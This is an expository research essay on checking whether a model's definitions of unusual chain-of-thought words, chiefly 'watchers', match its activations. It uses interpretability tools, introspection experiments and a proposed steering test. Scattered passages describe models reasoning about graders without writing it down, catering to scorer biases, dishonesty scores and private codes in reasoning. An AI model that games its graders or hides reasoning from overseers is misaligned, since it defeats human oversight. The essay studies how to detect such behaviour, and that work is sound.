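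X and Y will most likely tie for "gated on". If Yuntian Deng is right that much of Claudish comes from technical fields, any model trained on enough engineering text can work out what the term means. In a tie, the author's definitions would deserve no extra trust, though both sets would be good if they were right 90% of the time and not worth using if they were right half the time. A private advantage is more plausible for a word like "aggregator", whose new sense may have arisen in a single training run, but only OpenAI has the traces and checkpoints needed to test that properly.

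## Comparing definitions with the model's internal computation

The second-model control can show that a model has information about its own word that an outsider lacks, but not whether that information led the model to write the word. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. The model computes them in stages called layers, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token.

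Suppose again that a model defines "watchers" as "the people who review my work". A researcher could test this from the inside in several ways:

- Read the activations where the model writes "watchers", and see whether they contain information about people.
- Change those activations so that they represent a program, and see whether the model then behaves differently.
- Delete "watchers" from the chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes.

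A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, so reading them alone can't show that a definition explains the model's behaviour. Changing the activations can show this, but deleting the word shows only whether the model depends on it, regardless of what the word means.

### Reading activations as words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated a matrix:

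J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The derivative describes how a small change to it would affect the final layer at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those this activation would, on average, lead the model to output at some point.

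For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the lens showed "human" and "reviewer" at the word "watchers", that would support the model's definition, while "script" and "score" would count against it. The lens can detect at least some thoughts about scoring. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to the biases of the systems that score its answers.

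The lens covers only concepts with one-token names, so "grading script" would appear as separate words at best. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. A list with "human", "check" and "script" could mean that a person checks a script or that a script checks a person's work. Gurnee and colleagues found some lists that they couldn't interpret.

Other methods produce whole sentences. Patchscopes inserts one activation into the middle of a prompt, such as "The name of the city is", in a second model that is often a copy of the first. The second model then finishes the sentence. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for a whole text and trains the second model to answer questions about them.

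Both methods leave open whether the answer captures much of the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original h and the rebuilt version:

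L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

In this formula, z is the description and AR is the copy that rebuilds the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it, the descriptions pointed to reasoning about grading that the model hadn't written down. Someone would want to know something similar about "watchers".

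However, the formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in ordinary English, so the two copies could develop a private code, much as a reasoning model's vocabulary can drift when its reward depends only on the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the describer for moving away from its earlier wording. The descriptions stayed readable, but readable words can still have unusual meanings, as "watchers" does.

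### Whether the decoder is guessing

A model that describes activations may also work out what the original text was and then interpret it as any reader would. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six types of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They compared LIT and Patchscopes with a model that simply got the original text and the question. These are the average shares of correct answers:

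| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary model, which matched or beat LIT on four of the six types of question. They also tested cases in which the decoder had learned facts that the original model hadn't, and the decoder often used those facts in its answers.

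These results show that a decoder's plausible description is weak evidence about the model's state. If a decoder describes "watchers" as "human overseers", it may have reconstructed the sentence and made the same guess as the readers who discussed the word online. The results don't rule out that decoders sometimes convey information about the model's state, because the questions in the first test didn't require that information.

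A researcher could control for this by running the same passage through an early and a late checkpoint and giving both sets of activations to one decoder. The text is identical, so any consistent difference between the descriptions must come from the activations. If only the late checkpoint's description mentioned a scoring program, that would suggest the word's meaning had changed during training. The decoder would have to work on both checkpoints, though. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, it got none of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for a Llama decoder, but two checkpoints of one model should be much more alike than Llama and Ministral.

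The autoencoders' descriptions can also contain false details. For example, the description of a text about a historical dynasty might include a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur over several neighbouring tokens. This is a problem for "watchers", because a description could be right that someone or something is checking but wrong about whether it is a person or a program.

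*How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that claims about the model's state are harder to judge than claims about the text, which can be checked. A description of a baking recipe as being about dogs probably doesn't explain what the model computed, but nobody can rule out that it does.

### Changing the activations

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to change what a model represents. They replaced the component for one word in an activation with the component for another and left the rest unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations on the prompt about legs, its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, each with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

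One of their experiments is especially relevant to definitions. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and replaced the model's internal representation of that language with another while it read the question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

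The model used its representation of the language to answer questions about the language but not to write in it. Reading the activations wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task. There were only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was.

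A model could therefore define "watchers" from one representation and use the word in its reasoning because of another. The definition would then reflect something in the model but be wrong about how the word works in the trace. This risk is probably highest when the model writes "watchers" out of habit. When it works out what the watchers will check, the task is more like naming an author from the passage's language, and the same representation may underlie both the reasoning and the definition.

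In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether models can report on their own activations. He used a method called concept injection, in which he added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Models could sometimes name the concept. Hahami et al. and Pearson-Vogel et al. also ran injection tests in 2026.

"Sometimes" is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a model reports noticing something in 20 of 100 trials with an injection. If it also does so in 20 of 100 trials without one, its reports are not evidence of detection. Correctly naming the concept is better evidence, since the model is unlikely to name "lightning" by chance. But the injection may only have made the model more likely to output "lightning", without the model noticing anything.

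Gurnee and colleagues' version of the experiment partly addresses this. They injected "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 read the user's message, and the word became likely only at the point in the reply where the model had to name the thought. If the injection had simply made the model more likely to say the word, it should have done so elsewhere in the reply too. But they wrote the start of the reply themselves, including a claim to have detected a thought, so this version can't measure false alarms. With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". Even that answer may have come from the activations, because the lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the instructions.

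In these experiments, researchers put a known internal state into the model and showed that it can cause a correct report. This doesn't establish that the model's answer depends on such a state when someone asks what "watchers" means.

### Whether a report and a behaviour have the same cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this link without injecting anything. They call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. If a model correctly defined "watchers" by rereading its trace, the definition would be faithful but not grounded.

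A later experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to repeat Plunkett's, in which models learned the tastes of invented characters from the characters' choices. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good choices before it could describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. If the same is true of word meanings, a model may use "aggregator" in a new sense for much of its training before it can describe that sense, and a small model may never be able to.

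To compare the causes of choices and reports, Atkinson and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the 1,000-step and the 3,000-step models and froze them.
2. They trained a small set of extra weights on top of each, to learn the taste of one new character. They kept 32 characters for which both versions chose well but only the one built on the 3,000-step model described its choices accurately.
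3. They estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to the choices, and separately how much it contributed to the reports.
4. They computed the cosine between the two sets of contributions.

The average cosine was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In another test, only the weights that mattered most for one task were switched on, and the model was tested on the other task. The faithful models needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many of these weights to recover the same share of the effect.

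In this comparison, every faithful model was built on the 3,000-step version and every unfaithful one on the 1,000-step version. The longer training may have made the models process the two tasks more similarly for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting. The two groups' scores also overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say their method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. They suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices.

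Another of their experiments may explain why some reports fail. A 14-billion-parameter model couldn't describe its choices when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it's stored early enough for the later layers to put it into words. A new sense of "watchers" might likewise end up in layers where the model can use it but not define it.

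Researchers can also train models to explain themselves, as Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Li's team found that a model needs much less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. That fits with privileged access, although a model may also learn more easily to explain anything similar to itself.

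Training a model to define its words could change how it uses them. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. In tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on 27 transcripts still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is worst. When the researchers suppressed the lens components for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. If a developer trained a model to say that "watchers" means people, the model might similarly start to use the word that way. The definition would then be correct for the new model but would not be reliable evidence of what the word meant in the traces that prompted the question.

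### Removing odd words from the reasoning

Deleting text is much simpler than changing activations. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. When Jose gave models only the legible parts of their reasoning, their accuracy fell sharply. He concluded that the illegible text seems to help them.

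Some of R1's illegible text probably appeared because the company hosting the model had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code for R1 with a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. R1 also got more answers right (40.5% instead of 36.6%). On the questions where its original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

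Jose accepted that faulty setups had contaminated his results and that his paper didn't support some of its claims. He is still interested in the evidence that models get some use out of illegible text, and points out that such text may help a model even if legible reasoning would help more. When he sampled many answers to the same questions, legibility had little overall relation to accuracy.

Even if the drop in accuracy holds up in models that the host has set up properly, it could have several causes. Take the invented trace "38 crates of 15 make vantage 570 illusions, less 70 parted 500." The words "vantage", "illusions" and "parted" may contribute nothing, but someone who deletes the whole sentence as illegible also deletes two results that the model needs, 570 and 500.

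Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that written reasoning stores results in this way. Suppressing the strongest lens components hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school maths problems less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They think the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

Length is another possible cause. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, so even meaningless words might help. The deletion can also leave a text unlike anything the model would write, and that unfamiliarity may make the model do worse. A private code is possible too, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't favour it over the other explanations.

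Better replacements could separate some of these. A researcher could keep the numbers and change only the odd words:

| Change to the odd words | What a drop in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete them, keep the numbers | The words or the extra length matter |
| Replace them with as many dots | The words matter, not just the length |
| Replace them with other odd words, such as "gravel" | The choice of words matters |
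| Replace them with the model's own definitions | The definitions leave something out, or their wording disrupts the text |

Only the last row, a plug-in evaluation, tests a definition. The first three can show that "vantage" matters in a trace but not what it means, just as removing a part from an engine can stop the engine without showing what the part does.

### A test for "watchers"

To test a stated definition against the model's internal computation, a researcher has to turn the definition into a change to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a text description when they had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the couplet with "rabbit", and the decoder's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit"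 to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

That experiment checked the decoder's description, not a definition that the model had given of its own word. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps didn't start from the model's definitions either. A test of "watchers" could adapt the method like this:

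1. Ask the model for its definition and record it. Suppose it is "the people who review my work". Choose a control definition of similar length, such as "the program that scores my work".
2. Find a behaviour for which the two definitions predict different things. If the two logs disagree, for example, the model might add a note to explain why when a person will read them, but not when a script will.
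3. Write two descriptions of the activation at "watchers" that differ only in the definition. Turn both into activations, subtract the program version from the people version, and scale the result to length 1. Call it d.
4. Wherever "watchers" appears, remove whatever marks the activation h as being about people or about a program:

h′ = h − (h · d − m)d

Here m is the average of h · d for a neutral word such as "someone", so the new activation leans neither way.

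5. Let the model continue from several hundred traces, with and without the change, and count the notes.

If the stated definition is right, the activation leans towards people and encourages notes, so the change should make them rarer. If the control definition is right, the change should make them more common. These figures are invented:

| Wording in the trace | Notes without the change | Notes with the change |
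|---|---|---|
| "The human reviewers" | 70% | 50% |
| "The grading script" | 20% | 40% |
| "The watchers" | 25% | 42% |
| "The watchers", changed along a random direction | 25% | 26% |

With 400 independent traces in each cell, the margins of error are at most about five points, so the rise from 25% to 42% is too large to be due to chance. The rise supports the control definition because it shows that the activation at "watchers" was making the notes less frequent. The 25% rate alone would have suggested the same definition, but some other part of the prompt could have caused the low rate.

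The rows with known meanings are necessary because these tools often fail. If the change had no effect on "the human reviewers", a lack of effect on "watchers" would not be evidence about what "watchers" means. Even if the method works on the known rows, the change might have no effect on "watchers" because the information had already reached later tokens through earlier layers.

The researcher could then push the activation towards people in some runs and towards a program in others, and ask the model in each run what "watchers" means. If the definition and the notes both change to match, the same internal state can drive both. If the notes change but the model always answers "people", its definition probably comes from ordinary English. If the definition changes but the notes don't, the result is like that for the Spanish passage, which the model described as French while it kept writing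 in Spanish.
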